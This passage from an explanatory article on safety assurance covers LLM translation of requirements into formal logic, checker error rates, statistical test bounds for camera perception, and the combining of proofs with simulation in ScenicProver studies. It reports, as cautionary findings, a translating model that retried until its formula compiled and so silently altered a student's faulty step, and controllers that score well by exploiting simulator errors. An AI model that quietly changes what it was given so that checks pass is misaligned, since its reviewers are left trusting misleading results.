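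If 27% of formulas are wrong at the outset, and the checker accepts a quarter of those and 87.4% of the faithful ones, Bayes' rule puts the probability that an accepted formula is wrong at about 9% instead of 1.5%. The inputs come from different languages and tasks, so 9% is only an illustration, but it shows how much the result depends on figures the main benchmark cannot provide.

Mohammad and Sheikh report a natural error rate for a leading translation model, which produced unfaithful Lean statements 19.4% of the time. The rate fell to 10.3% when their system generated four versions, kept the one that did best on the probes and sometimes asked for a correction. However, they don't report what share of natural errors the probes catch. They report only that the verdicts agreed with those of experts almost as closely as the experts agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.77 against 0.81, where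 1 is perfect agreement). A company can't use kappa in Bayes' rule because kappa doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms.

The company could measure the rates itself. It would take a few hundred formulas that its model had written from its own documents, have people label them without seeing the checker's verdict, and count the misses. Most of the formulas would be faithful, so the company would have to label many to find enough errors. At an error rate of 10%, 500 formulas would contain about 50 errors. If the checker missed two of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

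### Two checks with the same blind spots

The two checkers, claimcheck and the single call, used the same judging model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their errors overlap. The published totals imply that both gave the wrong verdict on about 65 of the 1,296 Lean rows, whereas independent errors would have coincided on about 27. Requiring a formalization to pass both checkers therefore can't be assumed to reduce doubt below 0.1%, as it would if their errors on Lean were independent.

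Without assuming independence, a company can still calculate a safe bound. The share of unfaithful rules that pass both checks cannot exceed the 4.1% that pass the stricter one. The share of faithful rules that pass both could be as low as 70.5 + 87.4 − 100 = 57.9%. If the initial doubt is 10%, the doubt after both checks is at most 0.8%, which is no better than the 0.6% after the single call alone. To justify a lower figure, the company would have to count how many unfaithful rules pass both checks.

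Models from different developers may share fewer errors, but they can still misread the same sentence. If "after a year" in the handbook means a year of paid service, every model that reads only the handbook may take it to mean twelve calendar months.

### When a requirement has two readings

That example may have no right answer, because the handbook's author may never have considered unpaid leave. Labeling a benchmark means assuming that each requirement has one correct meaning. When nobody has decided what a requirement means, further checking can't reduce the resulting doubt.

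Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built a tool that lets the user decide which reading was intended. It translates English statements about Java programs into formal ones and tests them against the code. It keeps the most likely reading that the code satisfies and the most likely one that the code violates, since a programmer may be documenting the code or looking for bugs in it. It then finds a concrete case on which the two readings disagree. For a statement about inserting an element into a list, the case was inserting `null`, Java's marker for "no object". For the leave rule, it could be an employee with fourteen months' service, three of them unpaid.

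With a fairly small model, the share of the tool's formal statements that matched the reference rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another. The doubt is the share that still didn't match, which was 8.4% and 15%. In these tests, a program that knew the reference answered the questions instead of a user. Real users who are unsure what they meant would do worse.

Another approach is to stop requiring the formula to match the intention exactly. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, observe that a formula is usually either enforced or relied on, and that each use needs only one direction of an equivalence. A formula that engineers enforce must be sufficient, so that everything that satisfies it also satisfies the intention. A formula that they rely on must be necessary, so that it claims no more than the intention guarantees. In the braking car,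 engineers enforce the controller's contract, and a contract that makes the car brake slightly early is still safe. The proof relies on an assumption about the camera, which must not specify more accuracy than the camera's maker promises.

Suppose the company encodes the leave rule twice. The strict version requires more than twelve months of paid service, and the lenient version requires more than twelve calendar months. A full-time employee who meets the strict version is entitled to leave under both, and one who fails the lenient version is entitled under neither, so the chatbot can prove its answer in either case. Only employees who meet the lenient version but not the strict one, such as the one with fourteen months of which three were unpaid, need a ruling from the personnel department. Acar and Goldweber call this set of cases the ambiguity residue. It can be written as the formula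 "lenient and not strict", so the company can see exactly which question it has to settle.

Their system finds such formulas by search. A language model writes several candidate formulas, and a solver determines which imply which. The search for a sufficient formula starts with the strongest candidates and moves to weaker ones. When it moves from a sufficient formula u to a weaker formula v, a language model judges only whether the extra cases that v admits, written v ∧ ¬u, all satisfy the requirement. The formula v is also sufficient exactly when they do. For the leave rule, the question is whether an employee with more than twelve calendar months but no more than twelve paid months is entitled to leave. Only a wrong "yes" can admit a violation, because a wrong "no" just makes the company's rule stricter than necessary.

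An example from Amazon's cloud shows why choosing the most common candidate is risky. One rule requires all methods in a certain kind of deployment to have logging enabled, but it doesn't specify whether a deployment with no methods complies. A model wrote ten formulas for this rule. The largest group, with four formulas, allowed a deployment with no methods, while a group of three required at least one method with logging. Amazon treats a deployment without logging as a violation, so a vote would have selected an unsafe formula. The search stopped at the stricter one.

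Acar and Goldweber, of Amazon's cloud division, tested the method on 64 such rules and deployed real configurations to learn what each rule allowed. For 44 rules, all the candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, the search always chose a sufficient formula, which matched the expert's choice 18 times and was stricter twice. Taking a majority vote and asking the same model about each whole candidate separately were each unsafe in five cases, and the second approach also rejected every candidate in six others. The narrow questions clearly helped, but 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

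A larger test, with 152 statements, gives a less favorable result. A model flagged 13 of the chosen formulas as suspect, and people confirmed that all 13 were too weak. In ten of these cases no candidate was sufficient. Acar and Goldweber count those ten as abstentions, which gives them at least 149 safe results out of 152. But 149 is a maximum, because nobody inspected the formulas that the model had not flagged. The software also did not abstain in the ten cases. It assumes that the strongest candidates are sufficient, and people found afterwards that they were not. Counting the ten as failures leaves at most 139 safe results, or 91%.

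The guarantee also depends on the model's "yes" answers being true. Acar and Goldweber checked 30 of these with a solver, using the expert's formula as the standard. Twenty-two were right, one was wrong, and the solver could not decide seven because part of the context existed only in English. The answers concerned rules for cloud configurations, so these results do not measure the accuracy of Automated Reasoning checks, the Amazon product that resembles the leave chatbot.

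### People as readers

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from students using a tool in a university course. The tool translates their linear algebra proofs into Lean, checks each step and translates the result back into English. The model that writes the English does not see the student's proof. The student then compares the English with the original proof, as claimcheck's second model would. The researchers also observed 23 sessions outside the classroom use, and experts judged whether each formal step preserved what the student had written.

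Translations were unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 mathematically correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%), a difference obscured by the overall rate of about 3.5%. One common cause among the incorrect steps was that some mistakes do not compile in Lean. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix and the dimensions no longer matched, the translating model retried until its statement compiled, which silently corrected the error. Any pipeline that retries until a formula compiles could do the same to a faulty requirement, and an assessor who measures faithfulness only on well-written requirements will miss it.

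Students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. At those rates, a 10% doubt about whether a step is faithful would fall to about 2% after a student approved it, which is not much worse than claimcheck on Lean. This is encouraging, because none of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. But the result is based on only 40 unfaithful steps, and the researchers had asked the students to judge whether each translation matched what they meant.

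The students' habits were less reliable. They looked first at the steps with error messages. When they overlooked an unfaithful translation, it was usually because Lean had proved the altered claim and the step had a green mark beside it. This matters in a hybrid pipeline because people rely on the formulas that pass.

Showing reviewers the formal code does not solve this. Twenty of the 23 students said reading the Lean code gave them no extra information they needed, and the other three learned something only from its comments. Most reviewers will therefore depend on the translation back into English, which can also be wrong. It contained an error in four of the 40 unfaithful steps.

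Guo and colleagues required students to confirm every step before handing in their work, but most did so only at the end, once no error messages remained. The researchers also considered hiding the marks until the student had confirmed each translation. They feared that this would become tedious, because even a faithful translation often differs from the student's own wording, and that redoing rejected translations would add waiting time. A company that encodes twenty handbook rules once could accept the tedium and delay.

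## Bounding how often learned inputs break the proof's assumptions

The braking car's proof assumes that the camera system always estimates the distance to within 1.5 metres. No learned system can guarantee this, so the assessor has to replace "always" with a failure rate that tests can check, such as one braking event in 1,000. That rate is the second term of the sum bound, the chance that inputs fall outside the proof's assumptions.

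### How much error the controller can tolerate

The tolerance comes from the controller, not from the camera. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a perception contract, which lists the acceptable estimates for each true state of the world. Let x be the true state, e the environment (such as the weather), h(x, e) the perception system's estimate and M(x) the set of acceptable estimates. The controller g turns an estimate into an action, f gives the next state, and R is a set of safe states that the system should never leave. The contract must meet two conditions:

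> Conformance: for every x in R and every environment e that the contract covers, h(x, e) is in M(x).
>
> Correctness: for every x in R and every estimate y in M(x), f(x, g(y)) is in R.

For the braking car, M(x) contains every estimate within 1.5 metres of the true distance. Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and a model of how the car moves. Conformance depends on how a neural network responds to rain, glare and dirt, so researchers check it on data.

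The proof holds for every estimate within the tolerance, whatever the pattern of errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) presents a method that assumes the worst allowed error at every moment. Testers then only have to count how often an error exceeds the tolerance.

Engineers can reduce that count by widening the tolerance, but the vehicle must then brake earlier. With a tolerance of 3 metres, the braking threshold moves from 28.5 to 30 metres, and the obstacle must come into view from more than 33 metres away. The tolerance can also be asymmetrical. Only an overestimate of the distance delays braking, so a contract could allow estimates up to 1.5 metres above the true distance and 5 metres below it, if passengers will accept the earlier braking.

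Data can also show where a contract fails. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) worked out the conditions under which a vision-guided aircraft can land safely, and found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. Miao and colleagues used a contract in reverse while a simulated car was driving, working out which true states could have produced each estimate and having the controller act on the most dangerous one. This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the original system had been unsafe. They attribute the other 12 to a contract, learned from data, that did not fully conform. Because they chose scenarios that had already gone wrong, 12 in 45 is not a failure rate for ordinary driving.

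### How many clean tests a bound needs

To test conformance, engineers need the true distance, which they can get from a simulator or from an accurate laser on a test car. Decisions are harder to judge than distances. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe stop does not show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also show that logs that record failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A log for the braking car should therefore separate overestimates of distance from underestimates.

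Suppose testers run n independent tests, drawn from the operational profile, and see k failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound at confidence c is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 1 − c:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − c

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With no failures, only the first term remains:

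(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c, so p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

At 99% confidence, p is about 4.6 divided by n. Ten times as many clean tests therefore give a bound ten times lower.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 99% confidence | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 662 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 6,636 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 66,381 |

The testers have to choose the number of tests in advance, as Vin and colleagues do when they apply this bound to simulated drives. If testers plan 4,603 tests, see one failure and extend the series to 6,636, a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If the developers retrain the camera system after a failure, the testers have to restart the count, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

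Here, "99% confidence" means that a system worse than the bound would have at most a 1% chance of passing all the tests (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). An assessor's confidence that this system is no worse than the bound also depends on what the assessor believed before testing.

### Frames and braking events

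Developers often measure a camera system's accuracy per frame. Suppose the error exceeds the proof's tolerance of 1.5 metres on one frame in 10,000. At 30 frames per second, a ten-second approach to an obstacle contains 300 frames, and the proof holds only if all of them are within the tolerance. The sum bound gives a failure rate of up to 300 / 10,000 = 3% per braking event. If the errors were independent, the rate would be 2.96%, so the bound would be only slightly too high. For the bound to give a failure rate of one braking event in 1,000, the error could exceed the tolerance on only one frame in 300,000.

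Errors usually cluster, though, because glare or spray lasts longer than one frame (a thirtieth of a second). An approach contains 0.03 bad frames on average, however they are arranged. If bad frames come in runs of 60, or two seconds of glare, 0.03 / 60 = 0.05% of approaches contain a run, or one in 2,000. If glare spoils whole approaches, it affects one in 10,000. The same error rate per frame can therefore mean anything from 0.01% to 3% per braking event.

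The rarer failures are also more serious. At 20 metres per second the car covers two thirds of a metre between frames, so one bad frame at the critical moment uses up a third of the 2-metre gap. During sixty bad frames in a row, the car travels 40 metres and hits the obstacle at full speed. Engineers could make the controller brake 1.4 metres earlier so that it tolerates two bad frames in a row. They would then test the assumption that runs of more than two bad frames don't occur, and scattered errors would no longer count as failures.

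Clustering also weakens the test evidence. If frames were independent, 46,050 frames without an error would rule out an error rate of one in 10,000 per frame. But those frames come from only about 154 approaches. If glare tends to spoil a whole approach, 154 approaches without an error rule out only error rates of about 3% or more, whether per approach or per frame.

Testers can avoid the problem by counting each approach as one test, which fails if any of its frames exceeds the tolerance. They then need 4,603 approaches without a failure, or about 1.4 million frames, to support a claim that at most one in 1,000 approaches fails. Salako and Muhammad make a similar choice for software that monitors a self-driving car, counting each decision rather than each camera sample. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, suggest that the unit counted, called a demand, could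 even be a whole trip.

### When one test resembles the next

Counting approaches instead of frames deals with the dependence between frames, but approaches can also depend on each other. Fifty approaches on the same road on the same sunny afternoon may give testers little more evidence than five would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) mentions other causes of dependence: conditions can stay in a range where the software fails, a first failure can corrupt its memory, and a faulty oracle can miss one failure after another.

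Both of their papers use a model with two parameters. One, x, is the pfd, and the other, λ, is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. Tests are independent when λ = x, and results come in runs when λ is larger. The probability of passing n tests in a row is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 independent tests. If λ is 0.9, its failures come in runs of ten on average, and its chance of passing the same number of tests is 63%. Testers would need about 46,000 clean tests to bring this down to 1%. If λ is 1, every test repeats the first result, so the system has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests.

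Assessors rarely know λ, so Salako and Zhao calculate the least confidence an assessor could justify when slightly unsure that the tests are independent. In one of their examples, the assessor starts with some confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 100,000, and the system then passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can have 99% confidence that the pfd is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor instead thinks there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the 99% confidence bound rises to 1 in 10.

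The jump follows from simple arithmetic. A system that only just meets the goal of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. A far worse system whose results always repeat is much more likely to pass, so a clean record raises the probability of the worse system relative to the good one. A claim with 99% confidence leaves only 1% for all the bad explanations, and an initial doubt of 0.35% can grow enough in this way to fill that 1%.

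More clean tests eventually lower the cautious assessor's confidence, because the good system's chance of passing them all keeps falling while the chance for the system with repeating results stays the same. In the 2022 paper's examples, confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would under independence, then peaks and falls towards zero. Assuming independence therefore does little harm in a short series of tests but a lot in a very long one.

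λ = 1 means that the camera system either never fails or fails at every braking event, which is not how any real camera behaves. A single failure followed by a success would rule out λ = 1. Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can therefore help. If the assessor's initial belief in correlation is weak enough, a long run without further failures lets confidence approach certainty, although this takes many more tests.

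The extreme case describes a broken oracle, which reports success whatever the camera system does. Another 100,000 clean tests would not reveal that fault, but testers could find it in an afternoon by giving the oracle estimates with known errors. They can reduce the other kinds of dependence by spreading the approaches over many roads, days and cars, and by restarting the software between tests.

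### When the tests have the wrong mixture

Independent tests can still have the wrong mixture of conditions, as with the braking system in snow, but testers can correct for this by weighting their results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cats measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses mostly dogs measures 86%. If they weight their results by the proportions in Germany, about four cats for every three dogs, both get 90.7%.

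Other researchers have adjusted bounds for changes in how a system is used. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) calculates a new bound from the change in how often each segment of a program runs. This method suits conventional software better than a neural network, which usually performs much the same computation on every image. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) instead divides the demands into classes and allows each class to be more or less common in testing than in use.

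A simple version of this correction needs only each condition's share of the tests and of real braking events. If fog accounts for 1% of the test approaches but 5% of real braking events, and no other condition is underrepresented by as much, the real failure rate can be at most five times the rate under test conditions. A bound of 0.1% from 4,603 tests without a failure then becomes 0.5%. If the tests include no fog, this correction doesn't work, because the camera system might fail every time in fog. The bound on the overall rate is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%.

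Testing each condition separately takes fewer runs than enlarging the whole series. With 4,603 clean approaches in ordinary weather and another 459 in fog, the overall bound is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.145%. Each of the two bounds has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the total is 98%. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) also divides the permitted chance of error, in this case among regions of the system's state space, such as ranges of position. It uses the largest error from each run in each region, which avoids the problem of counting frames.

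All these corrections assume that fog in the tests affects the camera the same way as fog on the road. That assumption is hard to justify when the tests are simulated. Vin and colleagues say their guarantees hold for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Their simulated camera only adds a little random noise to the true distance, so no number of runs could reveal an error caused by low sun.

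### A separate record for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, extend the idea of separate bounds to systems already in operation. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. The record takes the form of a Beta distribution, which describes what is known about an uncertain rate. With no data, it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r successes and s failures, it becomes narrower and has an average of

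(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The system can't always identify which situation it is in. If it assigns an 80% probability to fog and 20% to clear weather when a failure occurs, the failure is recorded as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 in clear weather. Herd and colleagues get an overall figure by weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

They tried this on a neural network that detects people in pictures taken from cars:

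| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of finding a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

These figures are for single people in single pictures, including people who are distant or half-hidden, so they are not failure rates per braking event. They do show how much an average can hide, since the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk barely affect an average over nearly 25,000. The weighted overall figure is also 65%, but its measure of uncertainty is 21 times as high as when all the pictures are pooled, because it accounts for how little data some situations have.

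In the rarest situation described, a truck on a foggy night, the test pictures contained one truck and the network missed it. A plain success rate would be 0%. The Beta record gives 33%, with high uncertainty, which means engineers should collect more data. The estimate is reasonable but would be a poor basis for a safety claim, because it comes mostly from the starting assumption, which gives 50% before any truck has appeared.

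For a safety claim, a Clopper–Pearson bound is the better choice. In fog at dawn or dusk, 5 successes in 22 give a 99% lower bound of about 6%, well below the estimated 25%. Herd and colleagues class this situation as one where performance seems adequate but needs more testing. The data look worse than that, since the 99% upper bound is just under 50%. Both bounds assume the results for the 22 people are independent, but some of those people may have been in the same picture.

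Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures can also cluster within a situation, for example when people wear dark clothes at night. Dividing the situations more finely would help, but the number of situations grows quickly. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, and most would have hardly any data. Old results also count as much as new ones, so the record can still look good after the network's performance has declined.

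The method cannot reveal a situation that nobody thought to list. If the engineers record weather and time of day but not the height of the sun, approaches into a low sun count as clear daytime driving. If one in 200 approaches in that category is into a low sun, the camera system could fail on every one of them and its recorded success rate for the category would still be 99.5%.

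## Joining proved and tested parts into one bound

A bound on the camera system's errors covers only one component. To say how often the whole car keeps its distance, an assessor has to combine that bound with the proof about the controller and the evidence about the brakes. ScenicProver, a tool that Vin and colleagues built, combines them and lists the proofs, tests and assumptions behind each figure.

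The tool treats one simulated drive as one demand. Each drive produces a trace, which records the road, the car and the components' signals from start to finish. A contract consists of assumptions A and guarantees G about traces. A trace satisfies the contract if A is false or G is true, so a drive that breaks the assumptions counts as a success.

In the braking study, the contract for the whole car guarantees that the gap to the car in front always exceeds 5 metres. One of its assumptions is that the car in front never brakes harder than the car behind it can. If the car in front hits a wall and stops dead, that assumption is false, so the drive satisfies the contract even if the second car crashes too. The final figure doesn't count such crashes as failures, so to get a failure rate for real roads, an assessor has to add the chance that the assumptions are false.

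### Three kinds of evidence

A verification procedure takes a distribution of traces T and a confidence level c, and returns a number p. The procedure is sound for a contract C if

> P(p ≤ the probability that a trace from T satisfies C) ≥ c

In other words, p is a lower bound on the success rate, and the procedure sets it too high with a probability of at most 1 − c. ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence:

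| Evidence | Value of p |
|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | 1 if the checker accepts the proof, otherwise 0 |
| A series of simulated drives | The Clopper–Pearson lower bound at confidence c |
| An assumption | Whatever success rate the user states, at the confidence the user states |

Only the value for a proof holds for every distribution T. Assumed and tested values apply only to the conditions in which someone measured them. If a manufacturer measured its brakes on a dry track, the result is not a bound for a distribution that includes ice, and the tool cannot detect the mismatch.

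### The rules for combining them

When two components must both keep their contracts, the bound for the pair is

p = p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁ × c₂

This is the sum bound written in terms of success. The components' chances of failure are at most 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 2 − p₁ − p₂. If the second component has a proof, p₂ is 1 and the pair has the same bound as the first component alone. Components without proofs lower the combined bound quickly. For example, ten components with bounds of 99% give only 90%. The same rule applies when two contracts about a single component must both hold.

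Engineers can also replace a contract with a weaker one that follows from it, without lowering the probability that it holds. A sensor that is accurate to 0.1 metres on 95% of drives is accurate to 0.5 metres on at least 95%.

Adding failure chances is wasteful when two contracts describe the same component under different conditions, since only one set of conditions applies at a time. For this case Vin and colleagues introduce the weak merge. Let s be the share of cases that meet the first contract's assumptions, and let p₂ be a bound for the remaining cases. Then

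p = s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₂

If a proof covers 35% of cases and tests give a bound of 93.34% for the rest, the merged bound is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9334 = 95.7%. The merged contract guarantees only that at least one of the two original guarantees holds. If a sensor is accurate to 0.1 metres in sunshine and 0.5 metres in rain, the merged contract guarantees accuracy only to 0.5 metres. In both published studies, the two contracts have the same guarantee, so merging them does not weaken it.

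Engineers often don't know s exactly, so the tool also has a version that doesn't need it. This version draws cases at random, counts those in the proved region as passes without simulating them, and simulates the rest. It then calculates a single Clopper–Pearson bound from all the cases.

### The braking car

The car in this study has a radar, a laser and a camera, and a filter passes on the middle of their three distance readings. The simulated radar sometimes reads too high, especially when the car in front is narrow. The laser sometimes reads too low in weather such as rain or snow, and the camera has a little random noise.

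Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate to 0.1 metres when the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in good weather. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the middle reading must be too, whatever the camera reports. A Lean proof establishes this step. Wide cars in good weather make up 35% of the cases, which leaves 65% to test.

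Another Lean proof shows that the controller brakes fully when the estimated gap is too small. The speedometer is exact by assumption. The brakes, also by assumption, achieve the stated slowdown on at least 99% of drives, with 99.9% confidence. The published logs give these results after eight hours of simulation:

| | Tests cover all cases | Proof covers 35%, tests cover the rest |
|---|---|---|
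| Simulated drives that counted | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Drives with a distance error above 0.1 metres | 220 | 197 |
| Cases counted as passes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Bound for perception, at 99.9% confidence | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Bound for the car, at 99.8% confidence | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row is one percentage point lower than the row above because of the brakes. With the proof, 15 minutes of simulation gave a bound of 93.27%, higher than the bound from eight hours of simulation without the proof.

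Vin and colleagues describe the 91.55% as the result of testing the system as a monolith. The logs show that the figure also relies on the controller proof and on assumptions about the brakes and speedometer, and that the tests counted errors in the distance estimate. A test of the whole car would count as failures only the drives on which the gap shrank to 5 metres or less. It might well have given a higher figure, since many errors in the estimate do no harm.

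### The inspection drone

In the other study, a drone must stay more than 1 metre away from a wall and from the floor. The contract also requires it to make progress towards them while it is still well away from them, so a drone that hovered in place would fail. The drone makes two separate estimates of its position, one from satellite signals and one from camera images and motion sensors. It acts on whichever estimate puts it closer to the wall or floor, and its controller reduces the permitted approach speed to zero at an estimated distance of 3.2 metres.

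The proof assumes that both position estimates are accurate to 0.3 metres when satellite reception is good and the wind is within the rated limits, and that the drone responds to commands as specified in such winds. Reception and wind meet these conditions in 53% of cases. For comparison, the whole system was actually tested for eight hours and completed 1,752 flights without a failure, which gave a bound of 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. Combining the proof with 1,738 flights outside the proved region, also without a failure, and 1,980 cases inside it gave a bound of 99.81%.

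The Lean proofs that joined the braking contracts took manual work, some of it difficult. AI agents can now do much of this kind of work for ordinary software. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three codebases, with almost no human involvement, and found bugs in a drone autopilot. When proofs take this little human effort, engineers can cover any region for which they have trustworthy sensor guarantees, and most of the work is in obtaining those guarantees.

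### What covering a region is worth

In both studies, the proof reduced the bound on the failure rate to roughly the share of cases that it left to test.

| | Failure bound without the region proof | With it | Ratio | Share left to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 8.45% | 5.41% | 64% | 65% |
| Drone | 0.394% | 0.186% | 47% | 47% |

When no test fails, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 6.9 divided by the number of cases. The drone's 1,738 simulated flights were 47% of the 3,718 cases, so the bound fell to about 47% of its former value. A proof that covers a share s of the inputs therefore lowers the bound as much as multiplying the number of clean tests by 1 / (1 − s). Covering 35% of the inputs is equivalent to running about one and a half times as many tests, covering 53% to about twice as many, and covering 90% to ten times as many.

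The match is a coincidence for the braking car. The 1% allowance for the brakes is the same with or without the proof. For perception alone, the failure bound fell from 7.45% to 4.41%, which is 59% of its earlier value.

When some tests fail, a proof should help much less than the share it covers. If wide cars in good weather never cause an error, all the errors come from the other 65% of cases. An error rate of 6.1% over all cases, as in the tests without the proof, would then mean a rate of about 9.4% in that 65%. Multiplying 9.4% by 0.65 gives 6.1% again, so the proof doesn't lower the overall error rate. It can only narrow the allowance for chance in the sample, which was 1.3 percentage points, yet the bound for perception rose by three points.

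### A contradiction in the braking results

At a rate of 9.4%, about 340 of the 3,643 drives outside the proved region would have had an error, but only 197 (5.4%) did. For the overall rate to be 6.1%, wide cars in good weather must have had errors on roughly 7% of drives, although the proof implies an error rate of zero for them.

The tests over all cases put the perception system's success rate between 92.55% and about 95.2%, with 99.9% confidence, but the merged bound puts it above 95.59%. Both results are for the same guarantee in the same simulated scenario, so at least one is wrong. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the discrepancy.

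The proof about the middle reading is hard to fault, so the more likely problem is that one of the assumed sensor guarantees is false in the simulator. The radar guarantee is a plausible candidate, because simulated radar failures become rarer as the car in front gets wider but do not necessarily stop at 1.8 metres. If a guarantee is false, the argument for the 94.59% figure is unsound, though the car may still keep its distance on more than 94.59% of drives because many errors are harmless. The 91.55% figure does not use the radar and laser guarantees, so it is unaffected.

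Zheng and colleagues warn against reducing proofs, statistics and simulation results to a single confidence score, and they consider the problem of combining such evidence unsolved. The two braking figures support the warning, because a reader who saw only 94.59% and 91.55% would assume the higher one was the better result. ScenicProver prints the full tree of evidence under each figure, and the contradiction is visible only in those trees.

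The tree also helps when a component changes, which is one reason Zheng and colleagues want the dependencies made explicit. If the carmaker installs a different camera, it has to repeat the perception tests, but the controller proof and the evidence about the brakes still apply. The proof for wide cars in good weather also still applies, because it never relied on the camera.

### How much doubt the bound can bear

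Even without the evidence from the logs, an assessor would not treat a manufacturer's guarantee as certain. Suppose that a sensor guarantee fails on some fraction of the drives in the proved region, and count each of those drives as a failure. The car's bound then falls by 35% of that fraction:

| Chance that a sensor guarantee is false (invented) | Bound for the car |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94.59% |
| 1% | 94.24% |
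| 5% | 92.84% |
| 8.7% | 91.55% |

At 8.7% the proof of the region adds nothing, and the carmaker could have tested all the cases instead.

If the doubt concerns the guarantee as a whole, for instance because the manufacturer may have tested the wrong model of radar, leaving the bound at 94.59% and lowering the confidence is more informative. A 1% doubt reduces the confidence from 99.8% to about 98.8%, and a 5% doubt reduces it to about 94.8%. These figures are only a guide, since they mix the confidence of a test procedure with an assessor's belief. They do show that more simulation would not be worthwhile here, because raising the confidence of the tests from 99.9% to 99.99% would make almost no difference compared with a 5% doubt about the radar.

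The drone's gain is much more fragile, because the bound was already tight. The proof lowered the failure bound by 0.21 percentage points, and a guarantee that fails on 0.4% of the flights in the proved region would cancel that gain. Ruling out such a rate at 99.9% confidence would take about 1,770 test flights under those conditions, all with the guarantee holding, which is as many flights as the whole eight-hour series. Relying on a sensor guarantee therefore saves testing only if someone has already tested the guarantee. A sensor manufacturer can reasonably do this, since one long series of tests serves every customer who uses the sensor under the same conditions.

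The result depends much less on the assumption that all evidence is independent. Vin and colleagues need it to multiply confidences, so that two bounds at 99.9% hold together with 99.8001% confidence. Without independence, the chance that either bound fails is at most the sum of the two 0.1% chances, or 0.2%, which leaves at least 99.8% confidence.

A shared mistake in the evidence is more serious. If the perception and brake tests use the same wrong model of a wet road, both bounds can be too high, and neither 99.9% figure accounts for that error.

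### From the simulator to the road

All the test results above describe simulated vehicles. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) stresses that no simulator is perfect and that the gap between simulation and reality consists of many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical effect that the simulator reproduces badly. A controller trained in simulation can perform well there by exploiting the simulator's errors. If it is tested in the same simulator, it would then score well for behaviour that fails on the road.

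Real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, as *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) points out, so researchers look for ways to supplement a few of them with many simulations. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a method called prediction-powered inference. Engineers run each real trial again in a simulator set up to match it, and also run many more simulations on their own. In its simplest form, the estimate is

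real success rate ≈ average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the matched trials

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose a robot succeeds at about 60% of its tasks. An estimate from 100 real trials alone has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the simulator predicts the right result in 90 of those trials, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

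The method helps much less when failures are rare. A hundred real drone flights without a failure rule out a failure rate above 6.7%, at 99.9% confidence. If the simulator also predicted success on each of those flights, it could still be wrong on up to 6.7% of flights, so thousands more simulations could not tighten the bound. Engineers would need about 3,700 real flights without a failure to show by testing alone that the simulated drone's failure bound of 0.19% also holds for real flights.

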